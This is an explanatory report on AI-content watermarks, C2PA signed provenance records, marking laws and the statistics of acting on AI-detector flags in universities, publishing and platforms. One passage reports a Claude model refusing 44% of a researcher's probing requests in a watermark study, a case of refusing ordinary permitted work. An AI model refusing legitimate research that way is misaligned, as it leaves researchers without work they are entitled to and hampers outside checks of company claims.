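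Companies also had a commercial reason not to add watermarks. Willison (2024) quotes internal OpenAI documents about an April 2023 survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. OpenAI had a text watermark but did not release it. After Anthropic's announcement in August 2026, the business press reported that some users were cancelling their subscriptions in protest.

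A new EU law that requires marking gives companies that sell in Europe a stronger reason to do it, but coverage is still patchy. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, and developers who use its models through the API (the interface for other software) have to turn on the text watermark themselves. Anthropic marks text worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region.

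### Marks on genuine work

A mark shows that a company's tool processed an item, which can be true of honest work. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, Claude chooses every English word, so the translation carries a full watermark even though the ideas and structure are the student's. A reader can't tell from the mark that Claude didn't write the essay outright. If Claude only corrects the grammar, the mark will usually be too weak to find.

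Someone could also add a watermark to genuine content to discredit it, which is one form of the "reversal" attack that Young and colleagues describe. In court, a watermark on a genuine recording might satisfy the first step of draft Rule 901(c), and the honest party would then have to persuade the judge that the recording was authentic.

How hard it is to forge a watermark depends partly on the key. With a simple scheme, anyone who has the key that reads the mark can also write text that carries it, so publishing the key would let everyone forge the mark. TextSeal2 therefore uses two keys. The company can publish one, which allows a weaker test, and keep the other for a full test that can expose a forgery. ElevenLabs says that nobody can copy its SynthID marks onto audio it didn't generate, but gives no evidence.

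A watermark on genuine speech can also mislead detectors that aren't looking for one. If most of the fakes in a detector's training data carry a company's mark, the detector may learn to recognise the mark instead of the speech. Resemble AI's *The Watermark Shortcut* reports that one academic detector's equal error rate rose from 16.4% to 74.6% under the worst conditions, which is much worse than guessing. A commercial detector's false positive rate rose from about 4% to 13%. Resemble AI sells voice technology and ran the study itself, but detectors are already known to learn accidental differences between their genuine and fake training data. As more companies add marks, developers will have to put marks into genuine training recordings too.

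### Who can check for a mark

By late 2026, several large companies offered public tools for checking their own images and audio, but public tools for checking text were much rarer. The entries below for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and ElevenLabs come mainly from the companies' own pages. Those for Meta and Midjourney come from *Детектор сказал «не ИИ». Почему верить ему нельзя* ("The detector said 'not AI'. Why you can't believe it"; Antipov, 2026), a Russian survey of the official tools.

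| Company | What it marks | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Images and audio; ChatGPT's text in the EU; API text if the customer chooses | Anyone, for images and audio; approved research and similar institutions, for text |
| Anthropic | Text from supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organisations |
| Google | Gemini's text; images, video and audio | Anyone, for images, video and audio |
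| ElevenLabs | Audio, beginning with speech made by free users | Anyone |
| Meta | Images from its Muse Image generator | Anyone, through a preview version |
| Midjourney | Images | Anyone, through its own checking page |

OpenAI and Anthropic also attach signed provenance records to some files, and each has a free public tool that reads them. For audio, OpenAI recommends checking clips of 10 to 60 seconds.

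No single tool detects every company's watermarks. Antipov notes that OpenAI, ElevenLabs, Apple and Nvidia have adopted Google's SynthID technology, but that Gemini still recognises only the marks on Google's own content. A journalist checking an unfamiliar voice clip therefore has to try one company's tool after another, and none of them will flag a clip from a company that has no tool.

Companies have reasons to restrict access to their watermark detectors. Young and colleagues warn that attackers can learn from a public detector's results, and recommend extra safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys, before a company makes a detector public. But restricting access prevents outsiders from checking a company's claims about its watermark.

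Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to detect Claude's text watermark without the key by giving the model designed prompts and looking for a bias in its choices. A published test failed to find the watermark in any of ten initial set-ups. A redesigned test found a large shift in the choices of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says it marks, and little shift in two Claude models that Anthropic didn't yet mark. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, unevenly across the test conditions, and an unmarked model from another company showed a shift of the same size. By the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, the result was inconclusive.

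Anthropic gives its text reader to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organisations, among others. A university can therefore apply for access to check a student's essay, but an accused student cannot run the same test. Nemecek and colleagues observe that if a company's reader wrongly flags someone's text, that person can challenge the result only through the company's own tools.

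## Signed records of origin

Watermarks can identify AI content, but they can't show that a recording is genuine. Signed records can help show this, because a phone or camera can attach one when it captures a real event. C2PA records, the main kind, usually appear to the public under the name Content Credentials.

### One recording, from capture to check

Suppose a reporter records an interview with a state senator using an app that supports C2PA. When the recording ends, the app writes a set of statements about the file. The standard requires at least one, which indicates whether the app created the file or opened an existing one. For a new recording, the app also gives the type of source, such as a microphone or an AI model. It may add the time, place and device.

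The app then computes a hash of the file's content and includes it in the record. If anyone changes the sound, even slightly, or attaches the record to a different recording, the hash will no longer match.

Next, the app signs the record with a private key that nobody else should be able to use. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate links that public key to the app, and C2PA keeps a Trust List of the authorities that may issue these certificates. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, a product must pass a security evaluation to get a certificate, and the certificate shows how strict that evaluation was. An independent service can add a signed time-stamp as proof that the file existed by that time.

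Back at the office, the reporter shortens the interview and reduces the noise in an editing program that also supports C2PA. Because the sound has changed, the program makes a second record with a new hash and a list of the edits, and signs it with its own certificate. The new record includes the phone's record as part of the file's history.

A listener's software can then verify the signature, trace the certificate to an authority on the Trust List, confirm that the certificate has not been revoked, and compare the hash with the sound. C2PA advises developers not to display a record that fails any of these checks.

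The listener can't check the phone's record in the same way, because the edited file no longer contains the original sound, so they rely on the editing program's signed note that the original passed its check. The history can also have gaps. If the reporter had made a cut in a program that doesn't support C2PA, the record might not include it. Under C2PA, whoever signs the next version implicitly vouches for the cut.

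### What a valid record proves

A valid record proves that the holder of a particular key signed these statements about this exact file, and that nobody has changed the file or the statements since, though the signer may have lied.

A phone that hasn't been tampered with can still produce a misleading record. If someone plays cloned speech through a loudspeaker next to it, the phone will correctly record that its microphone captured the sound. C2PA's list of threats includes the visual equivalent, a photograph of an image on a high-definition television. A forensic examiner might notice the loudspeaker or the wrong room acoustics, but the signature wouldn't help them do so.

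A record doesn't normally identify the speaker either. Since version 2.0, published in January 2024, the core standard has identified the hardware or software that signed a file, not the people involved, although extensions can add a person's identity. A valid record from a phone would have been strong evidence that the Moss clip did not come straight from a voice generator, but it would not have ruled out an impressionist or a generated voice played through a loudspeaker.

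### Why better generators don't defeat signatures

Even if synthetic speech were identical to genuine speech, so that the total variation distance between them was zero, a forger would still need a signature from a trusted key to pass a signature check. They would have to steal a key, trick a device into signing, or get a certificate dishonestly, and a more realistic voice model helps with none of these.

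Other technical advances could matter more. AI systems that are good at finding software flaws might find them in signing devices. A powerful enough quantum computer could forge the kinds of signature C2PA uses today. C2PA leaves such attacks out of its threat list, though its explainer mentions future support for signatures designed to resist them.

The method depends mainly on adoption. Devices have to sign recordings, editing programs have to update the records, and platforms have to keep and display them. In February 2026, C2PA reported that more than 6,000 of its members and affiliates had live applications of the standard. That number doesn't show what share of recordings have a signed record, which is probably small. Young and colleagues list a Google phone and cameras from companies such as Nikon, Leica and Canon as supporting the standard, but no voice recorders. Audio support is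 still developing. C2PA added the Ogg Vorbis sound format and new ways to describe audio edits only in December 2025.

### The pug in the cockpit

In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Within about a week it confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had discovered. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later got the camera to put a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

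Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates, but the pug picture still passed because the available checking tools didn't check for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, the picture failed. Other checking sites continued to accept the falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

A stolen key or a certificate issued to the wrong person would cause similar problems. The thief could sign anything until someone noticed, the issuer revoked the certificate, and checkers learned of the revocation. If the certificate could not be revoked, C2PA might have to remove the issuing authority from its Trust List, which would invalidate honest users' records too. Time-stamps can limit the damage by letting checkers reject only the files signed after the theft.

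Genuine records sometimes fail verification too. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026) tested a video from Runway, an AI video company, and the checker rejected its certificate even though the authority behind it was on C2PA's list. Another generator, Kling, had begun attaching records signed with its own certificate, which no authority had approved. People who often see harmless failures may start to ignore serious ones.

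Two verification tools can also give different results for the same unaltered file. C2PA froze an older trust list on 1 January 2026, and developers may choose whether to keep accepting certificates from it. A file from 2024 could therefore pass in one tool and fail in another.

### Accurate records that mislead

Young and colleagues describe an attack that needs no stolen key. Someone takes a real photograph, uses an AI tool to make one trivial change, and lets the tool sign the result. The record accurately shows that AI modified the picture, but if a platform reduces this to an "AI" label, viewers may dismiss the whole photograph as fake. Young and colleagues recommend showing people where the edits are, with a small copy of the original where possible.

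A wrong or misleading label can be hard to remove. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that TikTok, Vimeo and YouTube told users they could not remove AI labels themselves, and that only one of the three offered an appeal.

Time-stamps can also mislead. Suppose a politician makes a promise the day before a scandal breaks. Someone could remove the time-stamp from the recording and add a later one, so that the promise seems to come after the scandal. The new time-stamp would be correct, since the file did exist at that time, but it wouldn't show when the politician spoke.

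### How often records survive

Records stored in a file are easy to lose. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* examined 19 commercial video models in November 2026. Eight attached C2PA records, ten attached the label prescribed by the Chinese standard GB 45438, and one attached nothing. Ordinary repackaging or re-encoding removed the C2PA record from all four clips tested. The Chinese labels also disappeared by default, but they survived when the person converting the file chose to copy them. Four clips is a very small sample, but C2PA also warns that platforms routinely remove or corrupt records.

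Tests on the platforms themselves have had similar results. The Washington Post uploaded an AI video with a C2PA record to eight large platforms, according to a copy of its report in the AI Incident Database. All eight removed the record, and only YouTube added a warning, in the video's description.

Platforms can read a record before they discard it, so tests of labelling measure something different from tests of survival. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that five platforms had correctly labelled 169 of 516 AI posts, or 33%. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a smaller test in September 2026 with 17 files from ten AI tools. Fifteen files had machine-readable signs of AI, such as metadata or a watermark. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%:

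| Platform | Uploads labelled |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |

The rise from 33% to 61% probably reflects some real progress, but the two tests covered different platforms and AI tools. Instagram and YouTube also put some labels in the description, where people have to tap to see them.

The gaps exist partly because platforms don't all read the same data. IPTC, which maintains a widely used photo metadata standard, examined Indicator's results from March 2026. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they didn't read the metadata field that Meta uses. Pinterest detected C2PA records from OpenAI but missed Google's. In the September test, Google's Gemini was the only tool whose files every platform labelled.

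Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their files again where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, but OpenAI's and Google's checking tools still recognised their own companies' content, presumably from the watermarks. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own AI label to the downloaded file.

The researchers also examined 500 posts, most of them found through keywords such as "flood" and "war". Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified on these subjects had a platform label, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. They counted a post as generated only if they could see clear signs, so the figure leaves out the most convincing fakes. Some of the fakes they counted may also not have come from AI.

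### Adding watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark can help a checker find a missing record. The company keeps a copy of the record on a server and hides an identification number in the content. C2PA calls a record with this kind of backup "durable".

Another backup is a fingerprint, a short code that software computes from the general content of a file and checks against a database. A slightly altered copy produces the same or a similar code. Nothing has to be hidden in the file, but two different files can share a fingerprint. Someone can also create such a match on purpose, so a person has to compare the files.

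C2PA gives an example of how a backup might help. A citizen journalist signs a video of civil unrest, and years later someone replaces the record and passes the video off as recent. A news producer uses the video's fingerprint or watermark to find the original record, which has an earlier timestamp. This works only if the journalist stored the record somewhere the producer can search.

Young and colleagues worked out what a checker should conclude from every combination of results. A record may be valid, fail to match the file or be missing. A watermark may be readable or not, and may lead to a matching record, a different one or none. The possibilities for fingerprints are similar. The team found 60 combinations, of which 20 allow high confidence. All 20 come down to two situations:

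- The file still has its signed record, and the hash in the record matches the file.
- The record is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored record whose hash matches the file.

Both situations require the file to match the signed version exactly. If a messaging app re-encodes a voice note, the hash no longer matches, and the watermark shows only that the note is related to a signed recording. Someone could still have cut the word "not" out of it. Young and colleagues recommend that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave weaker clues to forensic specialists. A public tool that followed this advice would show nothing for most forwarded voice notes.

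The analysis also assumes that a company generated and signed the content on its own secure servers. An ordinary camera or recorder without an internet connection can't provide the same confidence, because its owner may be able to tamper with the software. Young and colleagues consider tampering hardest to prevent on personal computers, where the owner can change any program, including the one that signs the content. Phones have better protection, and cameras could use secure chips. High confidence is therefore easiest for AI content from a cooperative company and harder for genuine recordings, including those that someone accused of faking evidence would need to authenticate.

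### Detectors as a last resort

Young and colleagues would use a detector only when a file has no usable record, watermark or fingerprint. They estimate that good detectors might be right about 95% of the time on images and video from known generators if nobody has tried to fool them. But people are most likely to believe a detector's mistakes when it has a good reputation. Someone can also use a detector to discredit a real photograph by having an AI tool make a close copy, showing that the detector flags the copy, and claiming that the original is fake too.

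Developers can reduce some of the risk by retraining detectors on manipulated images. In one Microsoft experiment, the success rate of attacks on a detector fell from 41% to 2% after this retraining. Young and colleagues also recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting how often they can use a detector, and hiding its exact scores.

Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in recommending signed records. The recommendation still makes sense because a valid signature on the original protects better against a false accusation of fakery than any detector's score. But the study acknowledges that most files will have no usable signal until C2PA is more common. For many disputed recordings, a detector will be the only automatic check available, though it is meant as a last resort. The study also calls detectors the main defence against content from downloadable or custom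 models, whose makers have no reason to sign it.

### When there is no record

In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. A missing record justifies more distrust when more genuine recordings carry one. Suppose that 5% of genuine recordings and one fake in 10,000 carry a valid record from a phone (both figures are invented). Finding a record then divides the odds that a recording is fake by 500, while finding none raises those odds by only about 5%.

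If 95% of genuine recordings carried records that survived sharing, a missing record would multiply the odds that a recording is fake by about 20. Wider adoption would therefore make the system more useful, but it would also make life harder for honest people without records. At present, when a file comes from a platform that removes all records, a missing record gives almost no information about whether the file is fake.

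Many viewers won't make that distinction. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But the labels also made them more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. If platforms label only some AI content, the unlabelled AI content may look more trustworthy than it would without any labels.

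### The cost to people who record abuses

Someone who films police violence may want a record that will stand up in court but doesn't reveal who they are or where they were standing. C2PA allows this, since identity is optional and a later signer can redact sensitive statements. In C2PA's example, a human rights organisation checks the footage, removes information about who filmed it, and passes on a version that still has a valid record. The person who filmed it has to trust the organisation with their identity.

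A redacted record still shows what type of information was removed and contains a signed hash of it. An attacker with a short list of suspects could compute the hash of each name and see which one matched. C2PA therefore requires software to add random data to each statement, which makes such guessing impractical. This works only if developers implement it properly, and the person filming can't easily check that they have. If a device signed everything with the same key, anyone could also link its anonymous recordings to each other.

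Signed records can put viewers at risk too. Some are stored on a remote server, and software that fetches one reveals the viewer's network address to whoever runs the server. C2PA points out that this could endanger lives in countries that prosecute people for viewing certain material. It also describes how an attacker might frame someone by hiding a banned image's record inside a harmless picture.

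The safest choice for some witnesses is to leave out the record or use a device that never makes one. If courts and viewers come to expect signatures, people may be less likely to believe these witnesses.

### Marking laws

The European Union, China and California require some companies to mark AI-generated content. Rijsbosch and colleagues, and Young and colleagues, describe the main duties:

| Place | Who | Main duty | Start |
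|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Companies that provide generative AI | Mark output in a form that software can read | 2 August 2026, with four extra months for systems already on the market |
| EU | Professional users of AI who make deepfakes | Visibly disclose that the content is AI-generated | 2 August 2026 |
| China | Services that generate or edit content with AI | Attach marks, and add conspicuous labels to content that may mislead | Already in force |
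| California | Companies that provide generative AI | Hide a mark in the output, let users add a visible one, and offer a public checking tool | August 2026 |
| California | Large online platforms | Detect, keep and display records that follow accepted standards | January 2027 |
| California | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Let users add a record to what they capture | January 2028, for new devices |

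The EU's extra four months ended on 2 December 2026. Its AI Act covers text as well as images, audio and video, but requires marking only as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The law exempts individuals acting privately, which probably covers many people who post deepfakes on social media. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks and mentions labels as one way to do so, but does not require them.

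China's newer labelling rules, along with the GB 45438 standard, took effect on 1 September 2025. Its earlier rules already prohibited people from deleting, altering or hiding the labels. Among the video models in the November 2026 census, more carried the Chinese label than a C2PA record. Because the two systems are separate, a checker that reads only one kind will miss the other.

California's law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", where feasible. Young and colleagues object that nobody can build such marks, because amateurs can remove visible ones and skilled attackers can remove hidden ones. From January 2027, the state will ban websites from knowingly offering AI systems that don't add marks. This may limit the supply of unmarked generators, but it can't control what people do with models they have already downloaded.

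The duty on large platforms deals more directly with the loss of records on upload. A platform that removes every C2PA record, as all eight did in the Washington Post's test, would have trouble complying in January unless it could show that keeping them wasn't technically feasible. Young and colleagues worry that, because the law refers to widely adopted standards in general, platforms may also display ordinary unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit.

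## How much error an institution can accept

Many disputed essays, novels and voice clips have no signed record or readable watermark, so an institution often has only a detector's score as evidence. Whether that score justifies acting depends on how common AI content is among the items the institution checks and how much harm it does to flag human work or miss AI content.

### How many accusations are right

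Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that flags 90% of AI-written essays and 1% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 1,000 of the essays, the detector flags 900 of those and 90 of the 9,000 human-written ones, so 91% of its flags are correct. If AI wrote only 100, it flags 90 of those and 99 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only 48% of its flags are correct.

With *b* for the base rate, the general formula is:

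share of flags that are right = *b* × TPR / (*b* × TPR + (1 − *b*) × FPR)

The likelihood ratio gives the same answers. A flag is 90 times as probable for an AI essay as for an honest one, so it multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 90. Odds of 1 to 9 become 90 to 9, which is a probability of 91%. Odds of 1 to 99 become 90 to 99, which is 48%.

A detector company can publish its error rates, but it can't say what share of a university's flags will be right, because that also depends on how many students use AI and which essays the university checks. If a lecturer checks only essays that already look suspicious, more of them will be AI-generated, so a flag is more likely to be right. This helps less if the lecturer was reacting to the same stock phrases as the detector.

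Limiting the false positive rate is not enough. Jabarian and Imas call a 0.5% ceiling stringent, but if AI wrote 1% of the essays, and a detector caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the rest, about a third of the essays it flagged would be human-written.

### What a false accusation costs

Jabarian and Imas advise institutions to set a higher threshold for flagging text as AI-generated when false accusations are worse than missed AI texts. An institution can work out how certain it needs to be with a short calculation.

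Let *p* be the probability that a student used AI, given all the evidence, and suppose that a false accusation is *c* times as bad as a miss. Accusing the student has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*, and dropping the matter has an expected cost of *p*. Accusing is the better choice only if the first number is smaller, which means:

*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *c* is 1 and the threshold is 50%, the "preponderance of the evidence" standard used in civil courts. If a false accusation is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and people often take this to mean that *c* is 10. Benjamin Franklin preferred a hundred, which gives 99%. American courts generally avoid putting a number on "beyond a reasonable doubt",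 the criminal standard, but people who do usually choose 90% or more.

If a false accusation is as bad as 10 misses (*c* = 10), the detector in the example is barely worth using. With 1,000 AI essays, accusing everyone it flags leads to 90 false accusations and 100 misses, which is as bad as 90 × 10 + 100 = 1,000 misses. Accusing nobody also leads to 1,000 misses. With only 100 AI essays, accusing everyone it flags is still as bad as 99 × 10 + 10 = 1,000 misses, while accusing nobody leads to 100.

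Blackstone's remark can also be read as a limit of one innocent person suffering for every ten guilty people who escape. By that reading, the detector fails even with 1,000 AI essays, because it misses 100 of them and wrongly accuses 90 students, when the limit would be 10.

In terms of odds, the rule is that the odds of AI use must exceed *c*. The evidence therefore needs a likelihood ratio of at least *c* times the initial odds against AI use. The table applies this to several actions, with invented base rates and costs:

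| Action | Base rate | *c* | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University records a misconduct finding | 10% | 10 | 91% | 90 |
| University asks for a rewrite | 10% | 2 | 67% | 18 |
| Publisher cancels a book | 5% | 10 | 91% | 190 |
| Platform adds an "AI" label | 15% | 1 | 50% | 5.7 |
| Bank asks a caller another security question | 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.1% | 10 |

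A university that can't get a better detector can still choose a milder response, which reduces the evidence it needs.

### Errors that add up

A 1% false positive rate applies to each essay, so a student's risk of being falsely flagged grows with the number of essays checked. If a university checks 40 essays by an honest student, and each has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the student has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) of at least one false flag and about a 6% chance of two or more.

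False flags probably aren't independent, because some people's writing style is closer to AI writing. Suppose they all fall on a tenth of the students, whose essays each have a 10% chance of a false flag. The average rate is still 1%, but over 40 essays these students would get about four false flags each, and nearly all of them would get at least one. An official who treated each flag as independent evidence would conclude that the student cheats habitually, when the detector had only made the same mistake about the student's style several times.

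A detector that wrongly flags only a small share of sentences can still flag parts of an honest essay. According to ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet*, Turnitin acknowledged in 2023 that its detector wrongly flagged 4% of human-written sentences, and the company advises against using the detector to accuse students. At that rate, an honest essay of 50 sentences would have two flagged sentences on average.

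*Reflective Practice*, a City University of New York page, quotes a teaching centre's estimate that a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag 223,500 of 22.35 million first-year college essays nationwide. This assumes that colleges check every essay and that students wrote all of them without AI, so it is an upper limit at that error rate.

### Proving that errors are rare

Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is *r* and a tester runs it on *n* human texts. The chance that it flags none of them is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*nr*) when *r* is small. This chance falls to 5% when *nr* is about 3, so a tester who sees no false flags can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 3/*n*. Showing a rate of at most 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 human texts with no false flags, or about 4,700 with one.

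Many published tests are far smaller. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes a June 2026 comparison of four detectors on 160 academic papers in four categories. Pangram did best. It detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and AI writing, and in 37 of 40 that a person had rewritten from AI text. But the test included only about 40 purely human papers, so a detector could flag none of them and still have a false positive rate of 7%.

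The test texts also have to come from people like those the institution will judge. Testing a detector on 3,000 novels and news articles without a false positive gives little evidence of how often it will wrongly flag first-year students writing in a second language. A university that wanted to promise a 0.1% false-positive rate to each of five groups of students would need 3,000 suitable essays from each group, or 15,000 in all.

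Many universities could find such essays in their archives, among work students handed in before ChatGPT appeared. Students may write differently now, though, partly because they read so much AI text. A university would also have to repeat the test whenever the company changed the detector.

### Universities

In January 2026 a New York court overturned Adelphi University's finding against Orion Newby, which was based on an AI detector's flag. Newby, a first-year student with autism, had submitted an essay in November 2024 after getting help from a tutor in a university support programme. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated. Newby denied using AI to write it, and two other detectors his parents tried scored it at 0%. The university recorded a violation and sent him to a plagiarism workshop. His parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second alleged offence could mean expulsion, according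 to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), annulled the university's finding against Newby without ruling on Turnitin's accuracy. The professor who reported Newby later emailed him, encouraging him to appeal and to say that AI had not written the essay. Marber held that this undermined the accusation. The university had also denied Newby an adviser, had the same official decide both the case and the appeal, and ignored the results from the two other detectors. The judgment does not find that Newby wrote the essay without AI, although CBS News reported that it did.

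Adelphi's own code required a preponderance of the evidence. In the example of 10,000 essays, a flag alone would meet that standard if AI wrote 10% of the essays, but would narrowly miss it if AI wrote 1%. The results from other detectors, which Adelphi ignored, could have mattered a lot. If each of those detectors misses 30% of AI essays and passes almost all honest ones, then in the 10% case one pass would lower the probability of AI use from 91% to 75%, and two independent passes would lower it to 47%. Detectors often make the same mistakes, so the right figure after two passes would be between 47% and 75%.

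Others have reversed decisions without going to court. In October 2026 a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*).

In *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized* (2026), Collins, an ethics lecturer, describes a milder approach. Collins ran every final essay through Pangram and wrote to each student whose essay it flagged as at least 60% AI-generated. The student could rewrite the essay or accept a C. Several protested that they had written every word. These protests were hard to use as evidence, since students who hadn't used AI would nearly always deny using it, and so would many who had.

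AI use was apparently common in Collins's courses. In an earlier term, students had pasted in most of the text of each of the first ten essays Collins opened. If half the essays come from AI, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90 is right 99% of the time, which would justify asking for a rewrite. The C is harder to defend, because an honest student who refuses to replace their own work gets it when the detector is wrong. Light editing is another risk, since Pangram often flags text that a model has only polished.

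Universities can get much more from a flag by using it to start an inquiry. Suppose 95% of honest students can explain their essays in a short interview, but only 20% of those who had AI write theirs can. In the example with 100 AI essays among 10,000, the university interviews 189 flagged students. About 72 of the 90 who used AI fail, as do about 5 of the 99 honest students. The share of correct accusations rises from 48% to about 94%, above the 91% threshold. This works only if interviewers judge fairly, which they may not do if they have already seen a score of "100% AI".

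Marina and colleagues suggest collecting short pieces that students write in class without help, so that teachers learn each student's style and notice when later work departs from it. They also describe grading students on their progress over the term, which makes submitting AI writing less attractive. But a student's style may change for good reasons, such as learning to write better.

### Publishers

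Publishers can lose readers' trust if they miss AI text, but a false flag mostly harms the author. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, lists both harms in *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted?*, including the loss of a contract and a reputation. A publisher that counts only its own losses will set *c* too low. So will a university that worries more about its reputation for rigour than about a wrongly accused student.

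In March 2026 Hachette cancelled the US edition of the horror novel *Shy Girl* and stopped selling it in Britain. The detector Pangram classified about 78% of the text as AI-generated, according to 凤凰网's *AI写作指控席卷出版业* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a WIRED article. The novelist denied writing with AI and said that an editor she had hired used it to revise the self-published version. If that is true, Pangram correctly detected AI use, but readers were wrong to blame the novelist for it.

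The Authors Guild's *Shy Girl and the AI Authorship Question* explains that standard contracts make authors guarantee that their text is original, meaning that a person created it. If a book contains more than a minimal amount of undisclosed AI text, the publisher may therefore be able to end the contract without knowing who used the AI. The Guild also asks what evidence Hachette had and whether it gave the novelist a chance to respond.

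Suspicion alone can be expensive. In August 2026 a doctoral student at Southern Methodist University lost a book deal worth more than $2 million after an editor accused him of using AI for parts of the book, according to Duke (2026, *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million*).

Another dispute, in November, concerned *Wild Horse Country*, a first novel that had already sold in several countries. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, reports that a UK publisher, said to be part of Penguin Random House, ran the manuscript through Pangram and raised suspicions of AI use. The agent dropped the novelist, although she had produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. According to a post by Kathleen Schmidt that reprints the agent's letter, two other detectors had not flagged the book. The novelist denies using AI (*Author denies allegations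 she used AI to write book*, The Bookseller, 2026).

Friedman, who writes about the publishing business, argues that drafts can't settle such cases. A writer who is stuck can give a chatbot notes and early chapters and revise the book with it over many conversations, so someone who used AI heavily may have plenty of drafts. Software that records typing has a similar weakness, because someone can retype AI text by hand, as Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, points out in a report by 凤凰网.

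Drafts are weak evidence that a writer didn't use AI. Suppose that 90% of honest novelists could produce 11 drafts and a notebook, and that 60% of those who had AI rewrite their book could do so too. Finding the drafts would reduce the odds of AI use by a third, which can't outweigh a flag with a likelihood ratio of 90. Drafts can also count against a writer. Friedman describes a novelist on the longlist for France's Prix Goncourt whose Canadian publisher dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early versions.

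Because novels are long, a publisher can learn more from the pattern of flags across chapters than from a single score. If a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each of 30 chapters, and the errors are independent, it will flag at least one chapter in 26% of novels written without AI. Such chance errors couldn't explain flags on most of a book, though a detector might still flag a writer throughout if their style resembles AI prose. When the flags fall on particular chapters, Friedman suggests asking the writer how they used AI. This is a sensible use of a detector if the publisher is willing to believe some of the answers.

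The publisher also has to choose the right detector. In the Authors Guild's test, some detectors recognised all the human writing and others were wrong about every text, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. The Guild wants publishers to disclose their methods and always let authors defend themselves.

Some publishers don't treat a flag as decisive. Granta, a literary magazine, and the Commonwealth Foundation stood by a story published in connection with their prize after Pangram flagged it, though the foundation said it was reviewing how it selects stories. Journals rely more on asking authors to disclose AI use. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) reports that editors at a 2025 forum held by the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, were unsure what to do when they suspected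 undisclosed AI use.

A magazine sorting unsolicited stories has much less at stake. *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it had to close submissions temporarily. Its editor, Neil Clarke, who doesn't use detectors, told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". If all the extra stories came from AI, the detector in the university example would remove 990 of them a month along with 11 human ones. Magazines reject most human stories, so a wrongly flagged writer would lose only a small chance of publication, as long as the editor kept the suspicion private.

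Detectors burden some writers whom nobody has formally accused. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter, told NPR that a prospective client's detectors had flagged a sample she wrote without AI. The client said the flag did not decide who got the job. McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas, so that her writing looks less machine-generated.

### Platforms and banks

A wrong "AI" label on a social media post usually does less damage than a wrongly cancelled book, so platforms can let a detector apply labels automatically. In the tests of Meta's detector described earlier, 88.6% of the posts it flagged were AI-generated. The odds that a flag was right were therefore about 8 to 1, which is good enough for any action where *c* is below about 8.

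That figure depends on the mix of posts in the test, where about 15% were probably AI-generated. On a part of the platform where 1% of posts came from AI, only 31% of flags would be right at the same error rates. The detector would wrongly label about 19,000 of every million genuine posts. An easy appeal would reduce the harm of each mistake, but not every platform offers one. Suspending an account or cutting off its advertising income does more harm than a label, so a person should review those cases.

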